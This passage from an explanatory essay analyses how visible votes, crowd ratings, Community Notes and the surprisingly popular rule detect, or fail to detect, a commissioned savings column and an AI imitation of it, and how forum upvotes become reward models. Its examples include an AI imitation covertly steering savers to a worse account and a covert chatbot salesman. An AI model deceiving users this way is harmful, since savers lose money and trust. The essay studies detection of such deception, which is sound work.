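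In another condition, each participant saw only the options that two earlier participants, picked at random, had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded it as the new participant's choice. With a starting majority of 93%, about 87% of people would have had no say. On two of the seven questions, the less appealing option kept its majority. Van de Rijt concludes that mistakes last mainly because people don't get to see the better option, and much less because they want to follow the crowd. Few websites are that strict, but those that move low-scoring posts out of sight do something similar but milder.

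### What the Music Lab dispute is about

Van de Rijt also found signs of self-correction in the original Music Lab data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched their ranking by appeal, with 1 being a perfect match. Even a group that chose without any influence would score below 1 because of chance, so he also calculated a benchmark for such a group.

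| Layout | Earlier half, average of eight worlds | Later half, average of eight worlds | Benchmark for the later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List sorted by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the grid, the later half had almost reached the benchmark. With the sorted list, which is more like a typical website, the match improved in seven of the eight worlds but on average remained well short. It got worse in the eighth world, where a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the most popular song in every other world.

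This seems to clash with the original paper, in which Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end, and thought that more participants probably wouldn't have changed the results much. But they compared the sizes of songs' shares, while van de Rijt compared the order of the songs. Suppose 60% of people would choose the honest savings column over a rival if they chose alone, and visible votes raise that to 80%. The votes have exaggerated a real preference without reversing it. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences, and disputes only that it often leaves the less appealing option permanently ahead.

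Exaggeration can still lead a site that flags low scores to flag honest columns. If readers slightly prefer an imitation to honest columns, visible votes might widen the gap until some honest columns fall into the bottom tenth.

### When a narrow lead lasts

Some experiments do end in lock-in, a lasting majority for the less appealing option. In *The marginal majority effect* (2026), Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues looked for a condition that distinguishes those experiments from the ones that self-correct.

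A crowd's influence curve, *f*(*x*), is the chance that the next person picks option A when a share *x* of earlier people picked it. A is the less appealing option, so *f*(0.5) is at most 0.5. If *f*(*x*) is below *x*, the next person is less likely to pick A than earlier people were, so A's share tends to fall. If *f*(*x*) is above *x*, A's share tends to rise. In the example with the 15% minority, *f*(*x*) = (0.15 + *x*)/2, which is below *x* whenever *x* is above 0.15, so A can never hold on to a majority. Under mild assumptions, lock-in is possible only if *f*(*x*) is above *x* for some *x* greater than 0.5, which means that some majority for A must tend to grow.

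That example assumes people respond smoothly to A's share. But some people may care only about which option is ahead, so that a lead of 51% to 49% sways them as much as one of 95% to 5%. The curve then jumps at 50%, and it can be written as

$$f(x) = g(x) + \frac{M}{2}\,u(x)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the part of the curve that has no jump at 50%. The function *u*(*x*) is 1 when A is ahead, −1 when A is behind and 0 when they are tied. *M* is the marginal majority effect, the rise in A's chance of being picked as it goes from just behind to just ahead. The appeal gap is

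$$d = 1 - 2g(0.5)$$

which is how much more likely people are to pick B than A when the two are tied. If 45% would pick A and 55% would pick B, *d* is 0.1.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that lock-in is possible whenever *M* is greater than *d*. The definition of *d* means that *g*(0.5) = (1 − *d*)/2. As soon as A edges ahead, its chance of being picked is therefore about

$$\frac{1-d}{2} + \frac{M}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M-d}{2}$$

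If *M* is greater than *d*, this is more than one half, so a very narrow lead tends to grow. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) complete the argument in an earlier version of the paper. The curve never slopes downwards, so A's lead keeps growing at least until its share reaches that value. But some people will always pick B, so the curve must drop below *x* again before A's share reaches 100%. There is a real chance that A's share will settle where the curve does so.

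With *d* = 0.1 and *M* = 0.2, and no other influence, people pick A 55% of the time when it is ahead and 35% of the time when it is behind. A's share will settle at one of those two figures, depending on luck early on. The probability of lock-in is at least

$$\frac{2(M-d)(1-d)}{(1-d)(1-d+M)+2M}$$

which is about 13% here. A majority of 55% looks as if a few more votes could overturn it, but each new group of voters also picks A 55% of the time. As the votes pile up, it takes a longer and longer run of bad luck for A to lose its lead. Most earlier models of lock-in need much stronger influence, and they usually end with nearly everybody choosing the same thing.

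Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. One was van de Rijt's, where lock-in never occurred in the main experimental condition. In another, by Macy and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, after learning which party's supporters had agreed more in their world. Lock-in there meant that the party less inclined to agree with a statement ended up agreeing with it more than the other party did, which happened with 19 of the 20. In the third, by Frey and van de Rijt, people answered 30 quiz questions while seeing how many others had chosen each answer, and lock-in occurred on only some of the questions.

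The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial on 28 of the 29 questions where *M* was greater than *d*, and on 5 of the 26 where it wasn't. (Two other questions had too little data to estimate *M*.) The difference is just as clear in individual trials. Lock-in occurred in 103 of 280 trials when *M* was greater than *d*, and in 8 of 249 when it wasn't. The results were harder to predict from *d* alone, especially when the appeal gap was moderate.

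The political experiment accounts for a large part of this success. Its participants learned only which party was ahead, so a one-vote lead had the same effect as a large one. The researchers also estimated *M* from the same data they used to check for lock-in. When they used separate data, the support was only moderate. Some trials had just 100 participants, so a few of the lock-ins might have reversed with more.

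The jump was largest for geometry questions, smaller for art history and smaller still for visual puzzles that needed no special knowledge. It also seemed weaker in matters of taste. People may go with a narrow majority mostly when they don't trust their own judgement. Choosing a savings account is probably more like geometry than music, since many people don't know what a good rate is.

### An honest column against an imitation

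No one has tested this model on imitations, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a website shows two answers to the question about $10,000 of savings. The columnist wrote one, and the other is an AI imitation that recommends the 3.1% account. Each reader sees the votes so far before voting for one answer.

Suppose 35% of readers would vote for the imitation when the votes are tied, so *d* = 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3. The imitation is then guaranteed some chance of lock-in only if *M* is greater than 0.3, meaning that readers are more than 30 percentage points likelier to vote for it when it is narrowly ahead than when it is narrowly behind. If *M* were 0.4, the imitation would have at least a 9% chance of staying ahead for good. If *M* were smaller than 0.3, readers would probably overturn an early lead for the imitation, although it could still stay ahead if they responded strongly enough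 to large majorities.

The appeal gap has a simple meaning if nothing else about the two answers affects the vote. As before, let *f* be the share of readers who notice the poor recommendation and *w* the share of those who vote accordingly. If everyone else splits evenly, then (1 − *fw*)/2 of all readers vote for the imitation at a tie, and

$$d = 1 - 2 \times \frac{1-fw}{2} = fw$$

Here *f* is the share of readers who notice the problem, not the influence curve. A gap of 0.3 therefore means that 30% of readers notice and vote accordingly, about twice the 14.6% who noticed any bias in the covert chatbot salesman. If 14.6% notice and none of them forgive the columnist, *M* has to exceed 0.146. If half of them forgive her, it has to exceed 0.073. If only 3% notice, it has to exceed only 0.03, even if none of them forgive her.

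Jumps of that size are common. Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated *M* at between 0.055 and 0.17 for four of van de Rijt's seven questions, and at more than 0.15 for 8 of the 28 quiz questions with enough data. Those estimates are rough, and readers might respond differently to savings advice. But an ordinary tendency to side with the majority could keep the imitation ahead if only a few readers notice what is wrong with it.

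If readers can't tell the two answers apart, *d* is 0 and any positive *M* is enough. Each answer is then equally likely to end up ahead, provided readers treat them alike in other ways. Running the vote for longer would make the winner's lead more secure, but it wouldn't make the honest answer more likely to win.

If readers prefer the imitation, perhaps because its jokes are better, self-correction works in its favour. Suppose only 15% of readers would choose the honest answer when deciding alone, but 95% of the first group vote for it because many of them happen to have checked the day's rates. In the table of groups, the honest answer then loses its majority during the seventh group and gradually sinks towards 15%. Only lock-in could keep it ahead in this case.

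This is possible because "quality" in these experiments means what people choose independently. Van de Rijt says that the higher-quality option need not have greater merit or be more truthful. In the quiz, Gelastopoulos and colleagues treated the answer fewer people chose alone as less appealing, even if it was correct, so self-correction could move a crowd away from the right answer. Asch's crowds would have returned to the truth because anyone could see which lines matched. Savers would return to whichever column they like better, and the commission would affect that only to the extent that they notice it and mind.

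Most sites show a single column and ask for a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the model, these can be the two options, with the thumbs-down as the less appealing one. If 14.6% of readers notice the commission and vote the column down, approval is about 77%, which makes the gap *d* = 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54. When the thumbs-down is just behind, its chance of being picked is (1 − *d* − *M*)/2. This can't be negative, so the jump *M* is at most 1 − *d*, or 0.46, which is smaller than the gap. So if the first few readers all notice the commission and vote the column down, later readers will probably restore its majority of upvotes.

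### How visible popularity changes what people make

In the Music Lab the songs stayed the same throughout, but writers on a real site can see what has done well and adjust. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had 1,008 people edit black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. Each person saw up to 12 recent pictures, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the collection for the next person. Each person aimed to make a picture that later participants would pick. In half of the 128 separate chains, each 60 pictures long, people also saw how many times others had picked each picture.

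When people could see these counts, they more often built on pictures that were already popular. The pictures in a chain became more alike, and new kinds took longer to appear. The Gini coefficient for how often people picked each picture was 0.69 with visible counts and 0.61 without.

Edits also differed when counts were visible. The odds that someone turned a picture into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and the odds that they extended a pattern already in it were 18% higher. Gautheron and colleagues can't yet say how much of this came from a change in how people edited and how much from their starting with different pictures.

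Other people then rated the pictures without knowing which condition they came from. For roughly the first 48 pictures in a chain, they rated those made with visible counts as worse-looking and less creative. Towards the end, the difference shrank and may have reversed, though the reversal could be due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that cautious edits slow improvement while most pictures are poor, but protect good pictures once they exist.

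Epstein and colleagues found the opposite effect on diversity. Animals were more varied in worlds where people could see votes. They looked at which animals attracted votes, while Gautheron and colleagues looked at pictures people made by editing earlier ones. In the editing experiment, a popular picture led to many similar ones, which may explain the difference.

Writers of savings columns may react like the people who edited pictures. If subscribers reward dry jokes and a warning about emergency savings, the columnist and anyone imitating her can see that and write more of both. Honest and dishonest columns would then be harder for readers to tell apart. A new format, such as a table of every account's rate, would make the 3.1% account look bad, but a writer who follows the vote counts might never try it. The experiment tested none of this, and its participants never learned how their own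 pictures had done. Writers who can see their own scores might respond more to votes, as the Stack Overflow users who wrote more answers after an upvote seem to have done.

### From songs to savings advice

The Music Lab's designers deliberately removed the influence of a trusted name, which an imitation depends on most. They chose bands so obscure that a student radio DJ and a website's music editor recognised none of them. (About 14% of the participants who answered a survey question said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band invented by the researchers.) No song therefore had a trusted name to help it recover from a bad start or keep a lead. A familiar byline might make the imitation more appealing from the first vote, and self-correction would then preserve that advantage.

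Self-correction also depends on later voters having their own reactions that differ from the crowd's. People who have heard a song know whether they like it, but most savers would share the crowd's good impression of the column.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and media coverage add to it. Their participants chose from only 48 songs, could take part only once and couldn't discuss what they heard.

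The models assume that each new voter comes from the same population as the last and chooses between the same two options. On a real site, a high score can bring in readers who know less about savings than the subscribers, which would change the appeal gap during the vote. Banks also change their rates often, so the 4.2% account might close to new customers before enough votes came in to correct a misleading early lead.

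## Ways of collecting ratings that might detect more

A site that collects anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and shows everyone the running total could instead hide the votes, rank columns differently, ask readers something more specific, or give some votes more weight. Several of these designs have worked well on other problems, and they address different reasons why the savings column might keep its high score.

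### Hiding the votes

Hiding the votes prevents herding, because subscribers can't follow votes they can't see. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, provides the mathematical case for independent votes. Suppose a group votes on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Then the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

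With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of that is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{101-k}$$

where each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. People who are barely better than a coin can therefore be very reliable as a group.

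By the same arithmetic, a larger crowd does worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. The savings column is a much worse case. If 14.6% of readers notice the problem, the same share that noticed the covert chatbot salesman, a majority of 101 independent voters will essentially never vote the column down.

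Hiding votes from other readers could still help a publisher who compares the column's approval rate with those of earlier columns instead of waiting for a majority to disapprove. Suppose 90% of readers normally approve. With 100 votes, chance typically moves that figure by about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 77% would stand out. With 1,000 votes, the typical movement is about 1 point, so even a fall to 87% would be noticeable. If readers could see the votes, herding might hide such a fall.

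Even secret votes aren't necessarily independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will probably make the same mistake. Similarly, the columnist's subscribers all read the same text under the same trusted name, and hiding their votes from each other doesn't change that.

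A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases where the evidence favours the right answer, plus half the share where it favours neither. If 2% of a site's columns are well-disguised imitations and the rest are plainly honest, a very large crowd could approve everything and be right 98% of the time while missing every imitation.

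### Ranking by what readers think after reading

A site can also show votes without using them to decide what people see first. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested this with 1,621 people and ten popular science stories. Each person chose a story, read it and decided whether to recommend it. As in the Music Lab, separate groups saw the same items. Each of the four designs had four groups of about 100 people.

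One design ranked stories by popularity, with the most recommended first. Two others ranked stories by the share of their readers who recommended them, which the researchers called quality. A story with 50 recommendations from 100 readers would rank above one with 80 from 200. The fourth used a random order. The popularity ranking and one of the quality rankings also showed bars comparing how many recommendations each story had.

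| Order of the stories | Bars shown? | Average share of recommendations for the top story |
|---|---|---|
| Most recommendations first | Yes | 50% |
| Highest share of readers recommending first | Yes | 35% |
| Highest share of readers recommending first | No | 27% |
| Random | No | 19% |

A different story won in each of the four groups with the popularity ranking, and in two of them the winner was not one that readers especially liked. With the quality ranking and visible bars, the same two stories, which readers liked about equally, shared the four wins. These results were significantly more predictable, but four groups per design were too few to show whether the bars still added unpredictability.

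A story's position and bar affected whether people opened it, but had no detectable effect on whether they recommended it afterwards. This suggests that people's reactions after reading can remain informative even when the ranking has influenced what they read. The result is less reassuring for sites where people vote without reading. The researchers also estimated quality by pooling data from all 16 groups, an advantage that real sites lack.

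For the savings column, this design would prevent a large readership from making up for lower approval. Suppose 770 of the imitation's 1,000 readers approve of it, and 270 of an honest column's 300 readers approve of that one. The imitation has more upvotes, but the honest column ranks first because 90% of its readers approve, compared with 77% for the imitation. If the imitation has better jokes and 92% of its readers approve, though, it will rank first.

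Paying some attention to popularity may help when people can't look at everything. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018), Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated choices among 1,000 items with quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the simulated users chose only by quality, picking an item of quality 0.8 twice as often as one of 0.4, the average quality of their choices was two thirds. When they chose only by popularity, it was one half, the same as choosing at random.

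Average quality was highest when about 30% of choices followed popularity, provided a popularity-based choice was half as likely to land on the second-ranked item as on the first, a third as likely to land on the third, and so on. If users looked much further down the list, or hardly beyond the top, popularity generally lowered average quality. "Quality" again means only appeal, so the best setting would also spread a well-liked imitation.

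A site that already has years of visible votes can try to correct them. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* models the chance that a vote on an answer is an upvote as

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

Here *q* is the answer's quality, *R* summarises how positive its earlier votes were, *L* is its length relative to other answers and *D* is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficients λ, ν and β measure the influence of earlier votes, length and position, and are estimated from the order in which votes arrived. The method then estimates how people would have voted if each answer had been in the same position with an even split of earlier votes.

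This method gives more weight to votes against the trend. In a made-up example, one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both have a net score of zero, but the method rates the first answer lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its downvotes went against a favourable majority. A saver's vote against a column with 400 upvotes would count for more than the next upvote, but so would a downvote from someone with a grudge.

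The researchers tested the method on 120 Stack Exchange communities. Since nobody knows the true quality of the answers, they compared its rankings with the tone of users' comments and with helpfulness ratings from GPT-4o, now an old model. On either measure, the method did better than both the site's own scores and an earlier correction method in about three quarters of the communities. In the politics community, the correlation with GPT-4o's ranking improved from 0.08 to 0.26 but was still weak, since 1 would be perfect agreement.

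The version they tested didn't include the author's reputation, although they say it could be added. If subscribers voted for the savings column because of its byline, the method would count their loyalty as quality. Even a version that corrected for the byline couldn't detect objections if readers had none.

### Asking readers something specific

A thumbs-up can mean that a column was useful, funny or by a favourite writer. If a site asks one specific question instead, a low score is easier to interpret. Most research on ratings of this kind has asked people whether news is accurate.

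Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each one. 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw each article's publisher. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

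The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating from eight laypeople who could see the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 people to get about as close. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a group of 26 laypeople who saw the publishers rated the first higher 86% of the time. Ten ratings per article cost about 90 cents, so a site could afford to collect them often.

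Crowds did worse in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021). The researchers chose popular new articles from outlets with a record of publishing false stories, and sent each one to fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans (described in their article *A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press, 2021). Everyone had to respond within 72 hours of publication. Simple majorities of ordinary people matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single fact-checker judged against the others. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%.

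The two studies differed in several ways. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so people may already have known whether the stories were true, and some came from mainstream outlets. Godel and colleagues' participants read whole articles, which gave a misleading one more opportunity to persuade them. The savings column is more like Godel and colleagues' articles because people read it when it is new and nobody has checked it. Unlike those articles, it appears under a name that readers trust. Seeing the publisher's name helped a little in Allen and colleagues' study, where the articles really came from the publishers named, but the name on an imitation is misleading.

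Asking people "Whose interest does this serve?" might work the way asking "Is this accurate?" does, but no experiment seems to have tried it. One possible objection is that questions about values have no right answer for a crowd to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and that matters of taste may not have one. This objection is weaker for the savings column. Once everyone agrees that the column should serve savers, whether it steers them to a worse account for the publisher's benefit is mostly a matter of fact.

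It is harder to make sure that raters can find the information they need. Allen and colleagues left out articles whose headline and opening sentence contained no factual claim, because their raters would have had nothing to assess. The column's fault is an omission, so a site could split the question into smaller ones whose answers people can look up, such as "Can you find an account with the same access and a higher rate?" Anyone with a table of rates could answer that in a minute. "Does the publisher earn money if you follow this advice?" is harder to answer, because the column doesn't mention the commission.

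A question like that might also make people suspicious of honest columns. It would be useful only if it raised the hit rate by a larger factor than it raised the false-alarm rate. In the shopping experiment, the minority who noticed a bias usually named the right books, which is a hopeful sign.

Asking for written reasons could make better use of the few who notice. Suppose a site shows the column to 26 people, each with a 14.6% chance of spotting the problem. The chance that at least one of them does is

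$$1 - (1-0.146)^{26} \approx 98\%$$

Even if each rater has only a 3% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is about 55%. One person's objection would barely change the average rating, but a sentence saying that another bank pays 4.2% would give an editor something to check. But false suspicions add up in the same way. If each rater has a 3% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest column, about 55% of honest columns will attract at least one complaint, so somebody has to sort the good objections from the bad ones.

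Random selection of raters also makes coordinated voting harder than it is on a site where people choose what to rate.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Users of the social network X do that sorting through a system called Community Notes. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and others rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who normally disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025.

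A note could fix two of the savings column's problems. It can link to the account that pays 4.2%, so other readers don't have to notice the omission themselves. It can also explain what is wrong with the column, which a low score can't do. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that people have been able to submit notes written by their own AI systems since July 2025. An AI that checks savings rates every morning might find the better account more reliably than subscribers would.

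The scoring model assigns numbers to notes and raters. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term μ is a general baseline, and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The model estimates the user's viewpoint *f*ᵤ and the note's viewpoint *f*ₙ as positions on a line, based on which users rate which notes alike. If both positions are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoints, and it matters most for publication.

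*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a version in which a note is classed as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, not helpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below, and otherwise as needing more ratings. X's full system has further conditions, including that *f*ₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

To see how this differs from an average, suppose 80 raters are on the right, with a viewpoint of 1, and 20 are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0, and the baseline μ is 0.2. Everyone on the right rates the first note 1, and everyone on the left rates it 0. The second note averages 0.8 on each side. Both notes average 0.8 overall.

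For the first note, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, so the note fails. The second note has *i*ₙ = 0.6 and *f*ₙ = 0, so it passes. A larger camp can't get a note published just by outnumbering the other.

The real calculation also shrinks large values towards zero, and it does so five times as strongly for helpfulness as for viewpoint. Laprevotte shows that this is roughly like starting every note with nine ratings of zero. If *k* people have rated a note, and r̄ is their average rating after subtracting the baseline, their generosity and the effect of viewpoint, then

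$$i_n = \bar r\,\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

A note with ten ratings needs an r̄ of at least 0.76 to reach 0.40, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. This keeps a few enthusiastic raters from publishing a note, but it also delays good notes. Only about 9% of notes on X are ever published, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta published 6%. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, a third of the notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had.

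Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as it has stronger support, on eight separate measures, than several notes X has already published. In a replay of X's records, this method published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X's system did, counting only notes that both accepted. Speed would also matter when rating a newspaper column.

There is decent evidence that published notes are accurate and effective. In studies that Laprevotte reviews, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Notes about money are especially likely to be published. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, compared with 6.7% of notes on immigration and 10.85% of notes overall. People on the left and the right both dislike being cheated, so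 a note about the savings column might have a good chance of being published.

### When both sides miss the same thing

Raters will have nothing to rate unless a reader, or a reader's AI, notices the missing account and writes a note about it. X's system also began as a way to deal with posts that at least some people already suspect, whereas the column is designed to arouse no suspicion.

Using the same formula to rate columns directly would not help. Suppose 97% of left-wing readers and 97% of right-wing readers approve of the imitation. With the same baseline and no shrinkage, the model gives it a helpfulness of 0.97 − 0.2 = 0.77 and a viewpoint of 0. The imitation scores very well because the formula cannot distinguish a column whose problems both sides missed from one that both sides rightly liked. The 3% on each side who object lower its helpfulness by 0.03, exactly as they would lower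 a simple average.

The formula could help if the imitation favoured one political side and the other side noticed, because it would record the disagreement instead of letting the larger side decide the result. But readers who know about savings accounts may not differ in politics from those who don't.

Community Notes already seems to overlook some disagreement that doesn't follow left-right lines. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each person and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first roughly matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second number improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it, while adding a third helped little.

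Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second measure and 11.7% of those that divided them most. This doesn't show that X was wrong to withhold the others, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model and the present rule would not have published them even with the second measure. But when the model has only one measure, these notes look like ones that nobody much likes, when one group likes them and another doesn't. Similarly, a column that annoyed only financially knowledgeable readers could look like a slightly dull one.

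Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome could make this worse. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the final verdict on each note, and new contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained on that side also moved closer to the middle.

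The researchers think that people started rating strategically. In support of this, people who had used the system before the change shifted more than newcomers. But Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so a lot else was changing, and some raters may have become less partisan. Even so, the incentive is bad for detecting the savings column, because a saver who correctly spots something that most people miss would lose points.

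Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings the model can predict consistently, whether or not they agree with the majority. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's, and it would protect someone who regularly takes a minority view. It might not protect a loyal subscriber who approves of every column except the one she checked, because the model would not expect her downvote and would give her less weight as a result.

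### Letting an informed minority win

Another approach is to look for that kind of surprise. Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people think it is Philadelphia because that is the state's best-known city. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia was the capital and how many others would say yes. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

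The rule works because the people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% say yes when it isn't. People who know both percentages but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and the rule picks "no", even though most people voted yes.

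The savings column would need a larger upset. Suppose a site asks, "Does this column put savers first?" and 98% of readers would say yes to an honest column but 85% to a commissioned one. Suppose readers know this and also think that one column in five is commissioned. Bayes' rule, which combines what a reader sees with what she already believed, then gives these predictions:

| Reader's answer | Share of readers | Chance she gives that the column is commissioned | Share she expects to say yes |
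|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85% | 18% | 96% |
| No | 15% | 65% | 90% |

On average, people predict that about 95% will vote "yes", but 85% do. "No" therefore gets 15% of the votes instead of the expected 5%, so the rule selects "no", the minority answer. An ordinary majority vote would approve the column.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on the questions about state capitals.

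The artworks are the closest parallel to the column. People pricing an unfamiliar piece tend to assume it is cheap because most art is, just as subscribers assume a column is honest because most are. When a piece was worth $100,000, an individual art professional had about a 30% chance of judging it worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The majority vote in effect counted the same assumption once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule compensated by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the votes supported it.

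The rule works only if some readers have better information, act on it and realise that others lack it. A subscriber who notices the 3.1% rate but forgives the columnist adds nothing to the "no" vote. One who thinks the fault is obvious may predict that almost everyone will object, which makes the "no" vote less surprising. In the example, though, the rule's verdict stays the same as long as those who notice expect at least 23% of readers to say yes.

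The rule fails more easily when the majority mispredicts how many others agree. If the readers who say yes expect only 80% to agree with them, the average prediction falls to about 82%. The actual figure of 85% is then higher than predicted, so the column passes. Such cautious guesses are common. On the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for most items, and the rule reduced errors by only 14%.

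The rule is also of little use when very few readers object. If 3% of readers object to the commissioned column and 2% would object to an honest one, the difference is one percentage point, and readers would have to predict each other's votes with a smaller error than that.

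## Turning upvotes into a reward model

Few forums ask users to predict each other's votes or explain their own, but they do have years of old scores. AI developers use these scores to train reward models that predict which answers people like. Copying millions of questions, answers and scores costs much less than paying people to judge answers.

### From two scores to one reward

Suppose the question about $10,000 of savings gets two answers on a forum. The honest one ends with a score of 12 and the AI imitation with 9. The developer labels the honest answer "preferred" and the imitation "rejected", and usually discards the scores.

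The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for an answer instead of predicting the next word. Call that number *r*(*a*) for answer *a*. The developer assumes that the chance of people preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

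Two items with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an item with a much higher reward than the other has a nearly 100% chance. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of comparisons in 1952, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes it as the usual choice.

If *p* is the chance that people prefer *a*, the same formula gives the reward gap:

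$$r(a) - r(b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60% win rate implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90% win rate implies a gap of about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, because adding 5 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

During training, the model sees only winners and losers, never a figure like 60%. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

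$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{preferred})}\right)$$

If one kind of answer beats another in 60% of pairs, the average loss is lowest when the gap between them is 0.41.

Comparing scores in this way can give a small minority a lot of influence. Suppose that, as before, 90% of readers approve of the honest answer and about 87% approve of the imitation, because 3% notice the poor recommendation. If ten people vote on each answer without seeing each other's votes, the honest answer scores higher in 60% of untied pairs. With 100 votes each, it wins about three quarters of those pairs. A publisher would probably overlook this difference in approval, but it becomes a reward gap of at least 0.41. This holds only if the answers are alike in every other way.

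### The first forum datasets

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used forum votes to prepare reward models for other tasks. Paid comparisons were scarce, so they trained the models first on public data and then on a smaller dataset for each task. They made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the "better" text was a page after an editor had undone suspected vandalism.

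For Stack Exchange, they converted upvotes to a rounded logarithmic scale and added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. They paired only answers that differed on this scale, so 14 upvotes counted as no better than 12.

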